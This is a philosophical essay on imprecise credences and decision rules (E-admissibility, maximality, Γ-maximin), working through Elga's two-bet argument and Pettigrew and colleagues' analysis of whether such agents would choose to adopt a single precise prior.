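# Whether an agent with imprecise credences would make itself precise

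## Credal sets, decision rules and three kinds of self-change

Standard decision theory represents an agent's opinions by one probability function and requires the agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For more than half a century, some philosophers, statisticians and economists have thought that this demands more exactness than the evidence often supports. They allow an agent to have imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions. Different functions in the set can give different options the highest expected utility, so the agent needs a rule for choosing in such cases, and there are several rival rules. Most of the debate concerns what these rules imply for choices such as bets and investments, but an agent can also use its rule to decide whether to replace the set with one probability function and maximize expected utility from then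 on.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code, but makes a change only after proving that the change would be useful according to its existing utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a formal model of self-modification. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the name of the policy it will use next, which can be its present policy. If such a program holds a range of probabilities for some proposition, it can use only its present decision rule to judge a rewrite that would shrink the range to one number.

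In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) use this situation to test decision theories. They call a theory self-undermining if it forbids choosing in the way it recommends, and they hold that no such theory can be correct. Discussing AI systems that build successors, Demski similarly claims in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. But the test can only count against a theory, since even a hopeless rule that permits every option passes it, as Pettigrew and colleagues admit.

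### One probability function or many

A probability function p assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to a proposition that is true in every possible state and 0 to one that is true in none, and when X and Y cannot both be true, p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y). The expected utility of an option a under p, written Eₚ(a), is the average of the utilities that a yields in each state, weighted by the probability of that state.

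A credal set, which some authors call a "representor", is the set P of probability functions that represents an agent's imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of it as a committee in which each function is one member's opinion.

People use credal sets mainly because evidence can be too unspecific to single out a number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which opposes imprecise credences, gives a good example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste looks arbitrary, and more computing power would not help, because what is missing is evidence. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who did much to develop the theory, insisted that this state differs from having an exact credence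 that one cannot identify by introspection. On his view there need be no hidden number to find, so an agent in this state that settled on 0.45 would be changing its opinion rather than discovering it.

Many authors also require a credal set to be closed and convex. Troffaes (2007) does so in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, as does recent work on learning agents such as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). A closed set includes its boundary, so an option's expected utility reaches a minimum over the set rather than only approaching one. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

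Convexity is the more contentious requirement, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of group opinion shows. Let p give X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, let q give them 2/3 each, and let both functions treat X and Y as independent. The even average of p and q gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, but it gives 5/18 to their both being true, where independence would need 1/4. So an agent that is sure X and Y are independent, and undecided only between p and q, cannot have a convex credal set without including functions on which X and Y are dependent. Pettigrew and colleagues do not require convexity. For a single proposition, convexity means only that the range of probabilities has no gaps.

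### Two bets on one proposition

Elga's case against credal sets depends on a pair of bets that are simple enough to show how each decision rule works. Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. The agent's credal set contains every probability for H from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent values each extra dollar equally.

Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Refusing a bet is worth 0. Under a member of the set that gives H the probability p, the expected values are:

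- Bet A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p
- Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

| Probability of H | Value of Bet A | Value of Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 |

Bet A has positive expected value when the probability of rain is below 0.6, and bet B when it is above 0.4. Members of the set between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore favour taking either bet, while members outside that range favour one and reject the other. The two expected values add up to 5 on every row, so an agent that refuses both bets passes up a guaranteed gain.

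### Three decision rules

Let D be the finite set of options open to the agent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, set out the three rules that matter most:

- E-admissibility, which Levi formulated, permits an option a if there is some p in P such that Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b) for every b in D. In words, a is best according to at least one member of the set.
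- Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, permits a if for every b in D there is some p in P such that Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b). It forbids a only when one particular alternative has higher expected utility under every member.
- Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin") selects the option for which the minimum of Eₚ(a) over all p in P is highest. The agent looks at the worst expectation that each option has anywhere in the set and takes the option whose worst is least bad.

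When P has just one member, all three rules reduce to maximizing expected utility. An agent that replaces its credal set with a single function will therefore maximize expected utility without having to change its rule.

When Bet A is offered alone, the options are to accept or refuse it. Accepting is better by 12.5 at p = 0.1, and refusing is better by 5 at p = 0.8. Each option is best under some member, so E-admissibility permits both. Neither beats the other under every member, so maximality permits both too. The same holds for Bet B, except that refusing is better at p = 0.1 and accepting is better at p = 0.8. The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "some p" and "every b", and the order makes no difference when each option has only one rival. Troffaes notes that the two rules always agree when there are two options but can differ when there are three.

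Γ-maximin settles whether to accept each bet, which the other two rules leave open. The lowest value of accepting A is −5 and the lowest value of accepting B is −7.5, while refusing has a value of 0, so a Γ-maximin agent refuses each bet when it is the only one on offer. But in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that a Γ-maximin agent that foresees both offers will take A and then B.

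According to Pettigrew and colleagues, some authors hold that an option permitted by E-admissibility or maximality is rationally permissible, while others hold only that the rule has not ruled it out. Either way, the agent is not indifferent between accepting Bet A and refusing it. An indifferent agent would accept if offered an extra dollar for doing so. But adding a dollar to both outcomes of Bet A makes its value 16 − 25p, which runs from 13.5 down to −4, and both rules still permit the agent to refuse.

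### Three ways for an agent to change itself

To apply a decision rule to a rewrite of itself, the agent needs a way to value the rewrite. Pettigrew and colleagues value it by its effects on choice. They define a picking strategy as a function that names the option the agent would take in each decision problem it might face, and they count the strategy as worth whatever that option turns out to be worth. They compare this to leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing what will be on the market. But "changing how one will choose" covers at least three things, and arguments about credal sets often shift from one to another.

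One kind of self-change is adopting a prior. The agent replaces its credal set with a single probability function and maximizes expected utility by it from then on. If it adopts 0.5 as its probability of rain, it will accept both bets. If it adopts 0.2, A is worth 10 and B is worth −5, so it will accept only A. If it adopts 0.7, it will accept only B. The new prior also affects every later decision in which rain matters and changes what the agent will conclude from a weather report.

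An agent can also bind itself to a plan and keep its credal set. For example, it might resolve to accept A and B if someone offers them, while its probability of rain still ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It would still use the whole set for any decision the plan does not cover. A plan could also cover every possible decision and always select what some single probability function recommends. The agent would then choose as if it had adopted that function, but Pettigrew and colleagues point out that its credal set need not represent some true, precise probability that it cannot identify.

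The remaining possibility is to change the rule for making decisions or the rule for learning. An agent that moves from Γ-maximin to E-admissibility may accept Bet A on its own, which it could not do before, even though its opinion about rain has not changed. Or it might adopt what Elga calls the midpoint rule and value each bet by the midpoint of its probability range, here 0.45, which makes A worth 3.75 and B worth 1.25. That looks like adopting 0.45 as a prior, but midpoint agents do not always bet as if they had precise probabilities. Elga at first wrote that they do, then withdrew the claim in the errata and credited the philosopher Sarah Moss with the correction. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities must be true, and the credal set contains every probability function over them. Each possibility has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5, which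 no probability function allows.

The usual procedure for learning is prior-by-prior updating. The agent drops any member of the set that gives the evidence E a probability of 0, conditions each remaining member on E, so that p(X) becomes p(X and E)/p(E), and keeps all the results. An agent could replace this procedure while keeping its credal set and decision rule. Pettigrew and colleagues consider such a change as a defence of self-undermining theories that build in risk aversion. They call it "a significant bullet to bite", because the agent's credences about the world would have to shift when it learned which decision it was facing, even when that is no evidence about the world.

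An agent that wants the certain 5 dollars from the two bets can either adopt 0.5 as its probability of rain or resolve to accept both bets. Only adopting 0.5 changes its beliefs about the weather. So the 5 dollars alone is not a reason for it to become precise.

### What a rule permits, what it requires and what is worth a price

Suppose the agent knows it will be offered only Bet A, and its present program would refuse. A rewrite would make it adopt a credence of 0.5, and it would then accept. Judged by its effects, the rewrite is worth 15 − 25p and keeping the present program is worth 0, the same values as accepting and refusing the bet. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit either choice, while Γ-maximin forbids the rewrite.

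A rule requires a change only if it forbids every alternative, and neither E-admissibility nor maximality requires the rewrite. For a change to be worth paying for, the rule must still require it after some positive price is deducted. Troffaes explains the strict preference behind maximality as a disposition to pay a positive price to have one option instead of another. The agent has this disposition when the lowest expected difference between the options, over the whole credal set, is above 0. For the rewrite the lowest difference is −5, so the agent does not strictly prefer it.

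The agent may still pay for the rewrite. At a price of 1 dollar, the rewrite is worth 14 − 25p, which ranges from 11.5 to −6, and both permissive rules allow it. An agent could therefore spend money to become precise without a decisive reason from its rule. This makes "it would pay to change" ambiguous for such agents, though it is never ambiguous for an expected utility maximizer.

With two options and a closed credal set, a change that maximality requires is always worth some positive price, because the difference in expected value is positive throughout the set and so has a positive minimum. This can fail if the set omits its boundary. If the range ran from 0.1 up to but not including 0.6, Bet A would be better than nothing under every member, but at any fixed price, however small, refusing it would be better under some members. With more options, E-admissibility can rule out staying the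 same even when no single change is better under every member.

An agent is reflectively stable if, given the power to change its beliefs, decision rule or plans, it would choose to leave them as they are. In the wiki entry *reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a weaker property, reflective consistency. A reflectively consistent agent approves of a successor that thinks as it does, but may approve of other successors too. The entry's example is a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. It approves of building another satisficer, and equally of building a maximizer if it expects the maximizer to reach the threshold. A stable agent's rule requires it to stay as it is, a merely consistent agent's rule permits it to stay or change, and an unstable agent's rule forbids it to stay.

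An agent can be stable against one kind of self-change and not another, and its stability depends largely on the decisions it expects to face. In the single-offer case, agents that follow E-admissibility or maximality are in the satisficer's position on adopting 0.5, while the Γ-maximin agent is stable against it. But an agent rewritten to adopt 0.7 would refuse Bet A, as the present one does, so that rewrite would be worth exactly 0 and Γ-maximin would permit it too. Any rule that values rewrites only by the choices they lead to will permit a change of belief that never affects a choice.

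## How an agent with a credal set can give up a sure gain

An imprecise agent has a reason to adopt a prior only if its imprecision costs it something. Elga's two bets are the best-known attempt to show such a cost. A bookmaker offers the agent Bet A and, as soon as it has decided, Bet B. The agent knows beforehand that both offers are coming, knows that its opinion about rain will stay the same throughout, and cares only about money. Elga then argues as follows:

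1. A perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
2. If perfectly rational agents can have imprecise credences, there must be an acceptable rule for how those credences limit their choices.
3. Every such rule either lets the agent refuse both bets or is unacceptable for some other reason.
4. So perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

The first premise excludes only refusing both bets, which gives up the certain 5 dollars. The agent may still take just one, and an agent confident of rain might want B alone. An agent with a precise credence can always satisfy the premise, because at least one of the bets is favourable at every probability of rain. But an agent that follows E-admissibility can refuse A and then refuse B, because each refusal has the support of some member of the credal set, even though no single member supports both.

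Elga adds that a suitable pair of bets exists for any agent with an imprecise credence in some proposition. Let the agent's probabilities for the proposition run from a to b, and choose numbers s and t so that a ≤ t < s ≤ b. If the proposition has probability p, let one bet have an expected value of k(s − p) and the other k(p − t), where k is the size of the stakes. Together the bets pay k(s − t) for certain, yet for each bet, refusing has at least as high an expected value as accepting on some probability in the set. In Elga's example, k is $25, s is 0.6 and t is 0.4. The most an agent can give up through a pair like this is k(b − a). At these stakes, that is $17.50 for a range from 0.1 to 0.8 but only 50 cents for a range from 0.49 to 0.51.

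### Elga's case against each kind of rule

Elga calls a rule permissive if it leaves each bet optional, as E-admissibility and maximality do. Levi had noticed that his theory allows such choices and accepted this, since he saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument. He can only ask the reader to imagine vividly an agent that turns down both bets while knowing exactly what is on offer.

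Strict rules, such as the midpoint rule, have the opposite fault of turning a range of probabilities into exact betting odds. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste, and the agent's range is 0.1 to 0.8. Under the midpoint rule, the ticket is worth exactly 45 dollars. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of 0.45, it is also too thin to support a price of 45 dollars, so the rule removes the point of having imprecise credences.

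What remains are global rules, which leave a single bet optional but make the agent's choices fit together over time. Elga considers three proposals:

- **Narrowing.** Acting shrinks the credal set. An agent that refuses A drops every probability below 0.6, and then it has to accept B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's opinion without any new evidence. If both a rain poncho and a suede jacket are permissible on a doubtful morning, someone who puts on the poncho would have to become confident of rain.
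- **Planning.** An agent that refuses A also forms a plan to accept B, and carries it out. Its opinion about rain does not change.
- **Sequences.** Each refusal is permissible taken singly, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

Elga answers the planning and sequence proposals with one example. Sally cares only about money and is very unsure whether it will rain. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B. In the other she is offered B without ever having been offered A. In both situations she has the same beliefs and can win or lose the same amounts from then on. Elga concludes that the rational requirements on her must be the same in both, but the two proposals forbid her to refuse B in the first situation and allow it in the second. He also sees no more basis for a bare requirement not to break plans than for a requirement not to break mirrors.

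This is the most disputed step. When Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on July 10, 2026, Michael St Jules asked why it could not matter to Sally that refusing the second bet too would leave her with a sequence she is bound to regret. Grilo found it very counterintuitive that this could matter to someone who cares only about money. Evan LaForge wanted to avoid the problem by treating the two bets as one decision with four options (A, B, both or neither). Accepting both beats accepting neither in every state, so the agent rules out "neither" and may choose any of the other three. LaForge later granted that this comes close to the sequence proposal, so the example of Sally applies to it.

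Another participant, simon, posted an account, worked out with the language model Claude, of a 1988 theorem by Peter Hammond. The theorem applies to an agent that treats every series of decisions as one choice among complete plans and follows the plan it chose, but also chooses at each later point as if it had just arrived there, with no past. If the agent's rule covers every finite decision tree, the theorem implies that it behaves like a precise expected utility maximizer. Sally's case is an argument for ignoring the past. Anyone who wants both LaForge's solution and imprecise credences has to reject the condition that the agent ignores its past, and say that Sally's earlier refusal affects what she should do now.

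### Looking ahead to the second bet

A Γ-maximin agent that foresees both offers will not refuse both, as Elga came to accept. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the reason with the same bets and the same range of probabilities. The agent first asks what it would do about B after each possible decision on A:

| Decision on Bet A | Lowest expected value if it then accepts B | Lowest expected value if it then refuses B |
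|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | −5 |
| Refuse | −7.5 | 0 |

The agent will accept B if it has accepted A, because B cancels the risk from A, and will refuse B if it has refused A. Its decision about A is therefore a choice between 5 for certain and 0 for certain, so it accepts both bets. A Γ-maximin agent has to refuse both only if it judges each bet on its own. The rule also treats Sally's two situations alike, since it would have her refuse B in both.

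Sahlin and Weirich defend Γ-maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Bradley and Steele argue more generally, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's remaining objection to Γ-maximin is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a different fault from giving up a sure gain.

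In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga needed to prove both that precise agents always obey the first premise and that no promising rule for credal sets does, but proved neither. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 come from valuing each bet by itself, but what an agent gains by accepting A depends partly on whether it will accept B.

Chandler's appendix closes the gap for precise agents with a proof supplied by an anonymous referee. A precise agent refuses B only if its probability of rain is at most 0.4. Then accepting A is worth at least 5 whatever the agent does about B, while refusing A is worth at most 0. So an agent that would refuse B has already accepted A. For credal sets, however, Elga's claim was too broad. Chandler proves that a Γ-maximin agent accepts at least one of the bets whatever its range of probabilities, provided that it knows its own credal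 set, is sure its opinion will not change, expects to choose rationally later and remembers what it did.

Even with all this self-knowledge, E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to give up the sure gain. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever it does about A. At a probability of 0.8, B is worth 10, so an even chance of taking it is worth 5. Refusing A is then worth 5, while accepting A, which costs 5 in expectation, is worth 0. So the agent may refuse A, and when B arrives it may refuse that too. St Jules suggests that such an agent should accept A because this removes any chance of ending up with neither bet. That would work, but it requires an extra principle, since E-admissibility alone permits refusing A because refusing is better at 0.8.

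Chandler also denies that the first premise is just an application of dominance, the principle that one should never choose an option when another is better in every state. The agent never faces a choice between "both" and "neither", because it chooses about A first and about B later. Chandler is right that the premise needs its own defence, and Elga only appeals to intuition. Still, I find it hard to see refusing both as anything but a mistake in an agent that could have prevented it.

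 Chandler leaves open whether anyone could supply that defence.

Mahtani accepts the calculation for Γ-maximin but doubts that real agents can make it. Mahtani argues that someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will decide on a whim whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. That person might decide differently five minutes later with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani takes this instability to be the mark of imprecise credences and concludes that an agent with them cannot work out in advance what it will do about B. This is a good objection to using Γ-maximin to describe ordinary people. It is weaker against an agent that follows Γ-maximin and knows it, because the rule settles what the agent will do. Under E-admissibility or maximality, knowing the rule is not enough to predict the agent's choice, because the rule permits either answer.

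### When the loss is a reason to become precise

Even if Elga is right about perfect rationality, it does not follow that an imprecise agent would choose to become precise. That depends on what the agent expects to do if it stays as it is. Suppose that before the offers it can adopt 0.5 as its probability of rain, after which it would accept both bets and earn 5 dollars. The gain from doing so varies with its forecast:

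| What the agent expects to do if it stays imprecise | Expected value of staying imprecise | Gain from adopting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse both bets | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin for each bet | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin for A and refuse B | 7.5 − 12.5p | 12.5p − 2.5 |

A Γ-maximin agent that looks ahead is on the top row. It gains nothing by adopting 0.5, and its rule forbids paying anything to do so. An agent that has a permissive rule and is sure it will refuse both bets gains 5 dollars by adopting 0.5 under every member of its credal set, so if its only alternative is to stay as it is, its rule requires the change at any price below 5 dollars. On the bottom row, the gain runs from −1.25 at a probability of 0.1 to 7.5 at 0.8, so the agent's rule permits the change without requiring it. An agent that doesn't know the bets are coming has no gain to count.

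It also matters which precise credence the agent adopts. Any of them satisfies Elga's first premise, but only one between 0.4 and 0.6 leads the agent to take both bets. If it adopts 0.2, it accepts A alone and loses 10 dollars if it rains. Under the member of its original set that gives rain a probability of 0.8, accepting A alone is worse than refusing both bets. Elga's thesis doesn't determine which credence to adopt, because it allows that the same evidence may permit several. On the forum, Jim Buhler asked Grilo why one should then hold one precise credence rather than another that is no less appropriate. Grilo replied that the evidence always fixes a unique one, which is a stronger claim than Elga's. An agent that only wants the 5 dollars doesn't need to choose a precise credence, because it can plan to take both bets.

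One might also reply that bookmakers who give money away are rare. This doesn't undermine Elga's thesis, which concerns perfect rationality and requires only one possible case, but it greatly weakens an agent's motive to make itself precise. If an agent sure to refuse both bets thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being offered them, adopting a prior of 0.5 for rain gains it an average of only half a cent from that possibility. The new prior will also affect every other decision that depends on rain.

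But such pairs do not have to come from bookmakers. LaForge gives the example of a donor who worries that climate policy will slow economic growth and that growth will harm the climate. The donor may be unsure whether either cause does good by itself, yet confident that supporting both is better than doing nothing. Two decisions can have this structure whenever each hedges the risk in the other, which is common.

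The agent also does not have to foresee the particular pair of bets. LaForge describes an agent that refuses A, learns only afterwards that B is on offer, refuses that as well, and attributes the result to a lack of information. In a defence of Elga drafted for the same discussion, Claude points out that a precise agent with equally little information would not have refused both, because a probability of rain high enough to make it refuse A is high enough to make it accept B. An imprecise agent that expects to be offered hedges without warning therefore has some reason to adopt a prior, since a plan that names particular bets would not cover the ones it did not foresee. The strength of this reason depends on how often the agent expects to be offered both halves of a hedge rather than only one.

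## Whether E-admissibility and maximality permit adopting a single prior

An agent that expects hedges to arrive without warning has to compare policies for choosing before it knows what choices it will face. Walley, like Elga, worried about cautious agents that refuse both halves of a hedge. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, replied that an agent that foresees both bets should consider them together, and that one that has no idea a second is coming has nothing to worry about. Levi added that an agent unsure whether a second bet will come can allow for that in its calculations.

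Pettigrew and colleagues show how to do those calculations. An earlier attempt, the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), assumed that the agent picks at random whenever its rule permits several options. The later paper starts with agents that decide in advance what they will pick. For such agents, both E-admissibility and maximality permit adopting any prior in the credal set. Both rules can also forbid ways of choosing that look harmless when each decision is considered separately, and E-admissibility forbids more of them.

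### What a picking strategy is worth

In the model, the agent is unsure both of the state of the world, such as whether it will rain, and of the decision problem, which is the finite set of options it will choose from. If problem D comes up, a picking strategy s earns whatever the option it picks, s(D), earns in the actual state.

Let μ(D) be the probability that problem D comes up, and suppose that this is independent of the state. The expected utility of s under a probability function p for the states is then

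Vₚ(s) = Σ μ(D) · Eₚ(s(D)),

where the sum runs over all the problems that might arise. (With infinitely many problems, an integral replaces the sum.) The agent's full opinion is now a larger credal set, and each of its members is a probability function over pairs of a state and a problem. The agent applies its decision rule to strategies just as it would to bets.

The model assumes that choosing a strategy changes neither the state nor the problem that comes up. This assumption would fail if a bookmaker could read the agent's program and tailor the offers to it. Pettigrew and colleagues exclude such cases because a theory can then recommend its own replacement for reasons that don't count against it. Their example is Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on a prediction of whether the agent will take one box or two. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, but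 they also recommend paying, before the prediction is made, for a pill that makes the agent take only one, because the pill improves what the boxes will contain.

### Why both rules permit any prior in the credal set

Suppose the agent considers adopting p, a member of its credal set. It would then follow an expected-utility strategy s, which picks an option with the highest expected utility under p in every problem. The argument that E-admissibility permits this is short:

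1. Let t be any other strategy. In each problem D, t also picks one of the options in D, so Eₚ(s(D)) ≥ Eₚ(t(D)).
2. Multiplying both sides by μ(D) and adding up over all problems preserves the inequality, so Vₚ(s) ≥ Vₚ(t).
3. No strategy therefore does better than s under p and μ together. If the larger credal set contains that combination, s is best under one of its members, which is what E-admissibility asks for.

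Maximality is weaker, requiring only that for each rival t, s does at least as well as t under some member. The member that combines p with μ meets this requirement for every rival. Troffaes uses the same reasoning to prove that every E-admissible option is maximal, whatever the options are.

The argument requires the larger credal set to contain p together with some μ that makes problem and state independent, but it doesn't require the credal set to be convex or the agent to expect a wide variety of problems. Pettigrew and colleagues show that the larger set meets this requirement if the agent has no views about what problems are coming, and also if the agent regards the problem as irrelevant to the state and has no further opinions connecting them. Under the same conditions, every option that E-admissibility permits in a single problem is picked by some E-admissible strategy.

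### One bet, but which?

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a bookmaker offers the agent Bet A or Bet B. Only one offer will come, and the coin has nothing to do with the weather. As before, A is worth 15 − 25p and B is worth 25p − 10, where p is the probability of rain, and the agent's range is 0.1 to 0.8. There are four strategies:

| Strategy | Expected value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | Priors in the set that yield it |
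|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | 7.5 − 12.5p | 6.25 | 1.25 | −2.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Accept whichever comes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only B | 12.5p − 5 | −3.75 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Refuse whichever comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

At exactly 0.4 and 0.6, two strategies tie because one of the bets then has an expected value of zero. Every prior in the set leads to one of the top three strategies, so both rules permit adopting any of these priors. They permit adopting 0.1, which leads to accepting only A, although that strategy has a negative expected value if the probability of rain is 0.8.

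The strategy of accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected value 2.5 higher than the strategy of refusing whichever is offered, under every member of the set. E-admissibility and maximality therefore both forbid the strategy of refusing. Yet once either bet is offered, both rules permit the agent to refuse it. An agent can therefore follow its rule in every problem it might face and still have a strategy that the same rule forbids.

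This resembles Elga's case, but the loss here is expected, not certain. Elga's agent receives both offers and gives up a sure 5 dollars. Here only one offer comes, and if it is A and it rains, the agent that accepts loses 10 dollars while the agent that refuses loses nothing. The 2.5 dollars is an average over the two outcomes of the coin toss. This average is the same in rain and in sunshine, so it doesn't depend on the credal set, but it does require a definite probability for the coin.

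### What E-admissibility leaves open

E-admissibility permits practically nothing but expected-utility strategies if the decision problem and the state are independent under every member of the larger credal set, a condition Pettigrew and colleagues call complete independence.

To see why, suppose that t is best under some member, which combines p with μ, but that μ gives positive probability to the problems in which t picks an option that is not best under p. Replacing each of those picks with one that is best under p, and keeping the rest, gives a strategy that does better in those problems and no worse in any other. That contradicts the assumption that t is best under that member. So t must be an expected-utility strategy for p, except perhaps in problems to which μ gives a total probability of 0. This exception is what "almost surely" means in the paper's statement of the result.

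The exception can matter if the agent's opinions about the offer range all the way to certainty that A will come. One member of the larger set then gives A a probability of 1 and rain a probability of 0.8. Under that member, refusing A is best and the strategy's response to B makes no difference, so E-admissibility permits refusing both. If every member gives each offer a positive probability, E-admissibility again forbids refusing both, because refusing A is best only if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, and refusing B is best only if it is at most 0.4.

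Complete independence is a strong assumption and is easily confused with a weaker one. An agent might assume only that learning which bet is on offer would not change the highest price it would pay for any gamble on the weather. The offer is then uninformative about the weather according to the credal set as a whole, but it can still be informative according to a single member. For example, one member may give rain a probability of 0.8 if A is offered and 0.1 if B is offered. Under that member, A is worth −5 and B is worth −7.5, so it is best to refuse whichever bet is offered, and E-admissibility permits the agent to do so.

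Complete independence is hard to deny when the offers depend on a coin toss. It is less obvious when they come from a bookmaker, who may be offering a bet against rain because of a forecast the agent has not seen. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result for such cases, in which an expected-utility strategy uses one member's probabilities conditional on the problem the agent faces. The agent must still use the same member throughout, but that member's probability of rain may vary with the offer.

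### Coordinating decisions of which only one will arise

An agent that uses one function throughout coordinates its choices across problems of which it will face only one. The paper calls this "modal coordination" and illustrates it with two problems. In each, the agent chooses between a sure 10 pounds and a bet that pays 20 pounds. The bet pays if some proposition X is false in the first problem, and if X is true in the second. An expected utility maximizer that strictly prefers the sure money in one problem strictly prefers the bet in the other.

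Suppose the two problems are equally likely and the credal set has just two members, which give X probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Taking the sure money in both problems is worth 10. At 0.3, betting on X being false and taking the sure money in the other problem is worth 12. At 0.7, betting on X being true and taking the sure money in the other problem is also worth 12. Under each member, some other strategy does better than taking the sure money in both problems, so E-admissibility forbids doing that.

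Each member of the set recommends a strategy that is worth only 8 under the other member. No strategy is better under both members than taking the sure money every time, so maximality permits doing that. If the set also contained 0.5, E-admissibility would permit it too, because all four strategies are worth 10 at 0.5. So an agent can fail to coordinate without passing up a strategy that is better under every member of its credal set.

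Pettigrew and colleagues concede that one might doubt whether such coordination has value. The doubt has more force in the example with the sure 10 pounds than in the case of Bets A and B, where the agent could raise its expected earnings by 2.5 whatever the probability of rain. With the sure 10 pounds, the case against the uncoordinated strategy rests entirely on the principle that one should choose only what ranks highest under some member of the credal set. Levi accepts that principle and compares it to the rule that one should never judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a serious possibility.

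### An option that no prior favours

Maximality has no such principle, and the two rules can differ even in a single decision. Suppose the agent must choose between 10 dollars if it rains, 10 dollars if it does not rain, and a sure 4 dollars. If p is the probability of rain, their expected values are 10p, 10 − 10p and 4. At every value of p, one of the two bets is worth at least 5, so the sure 4 is never the best option and is not E-admissible. Maximality compares options two at a time. The sure 4 is better than the bet on rain when p is below 0.4, and better than the bet against rain when p is above 0.6. If the agent's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, neither bet is better than the sure 4 across the whole range, so the sure 4 is maximal. Schervish and colleagues use a scaled-down version of this example to separate the two rules.

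Now suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between the two bets. The toss is worth 5 whatever the probability of rain, which is more than 4 under every member, so maximality now forbids the sure 4 as well. Troffaes gives an example with narrower margins. A sure 2.35 is maximal until the agent may choose one bet with a probability of 20% and another with a probability of 80%, a mixture worth 2.40 under every member. Adding mixtures cannot rule out an E-admissible option, because if an option is best under p, the value of any mixture under p is an average of values no higher than that option's.

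Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures of the options are available. If they are, E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever the credal set is closed and convex. Levi objected that it is unusual for every mixture to be available, and that if this were always the case, nobody would face a choice between just two options.

Levi's main complaint, however, was that maximality discards information about how much is at stake. Suppose an agent can take one of two gambles on opposite outcomes, each of which wins 55 dollars or loses 45, or decline both. At every probability, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least 5 dollars, so declining is never best. If each gamble instead wins 45 or loses 55, declining is best when the probability is close to one half. For an agent whose credences range from 0 to 1, maximality permits all three options in both cases, while E-admissibility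 permits declining only in the second. A defender of maximality can reply that even in the first case, there is no one option that the agent ought to have chosen instead of declining. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough to justify a choice.

### How Wald's theorem closes the gap

Maximality and E-admissibility can also differ over strategies. Suppose the bookmaker offers Bet A with chance 0.9 and Bet B with chance 0.1. Accepting whichever bet is offered is then worth 12.5 − 20p, which falls to −3.5 when the probability of rain is 0.8. This strategy no longer beats refusing under every prior in the set, and neither does accepting only A or only B. Maximality therefore permits refusing whichever bet is offered, although no prior recommends it. Pettigrew and colleagues report the same effect in a similar pair of problems about an urn, where maximality permits every strategy once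 one of the problems has a chance of only 0.1.

We can close the gap with the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. In its simplest form, the theorem applies to a convex set of options, meaning one that also contains everything an agent could achieve by randomizing between any two of its options. It implies that every option in such a set is either best under some probability function or worse than some other option in every state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) traces the first key results of this kind to Wald, who needed strong continuity assumptions to prove them. The proof is easier with finitely many states and bounded utilities.

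*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that the idea behind the theorem is geometric. We can plot each option as a point, with its payoff if it rains on the horizontal axis and its payoff if it does not on the vertical axis. In the three-option example, the bets lie at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the sure 4 lies at (4, 4). Randomizing between the bets gives the points on the straight line between them. One of these is (5, 5), which is above and to the right of (4, 4), so the sure 4 is worse in both states.

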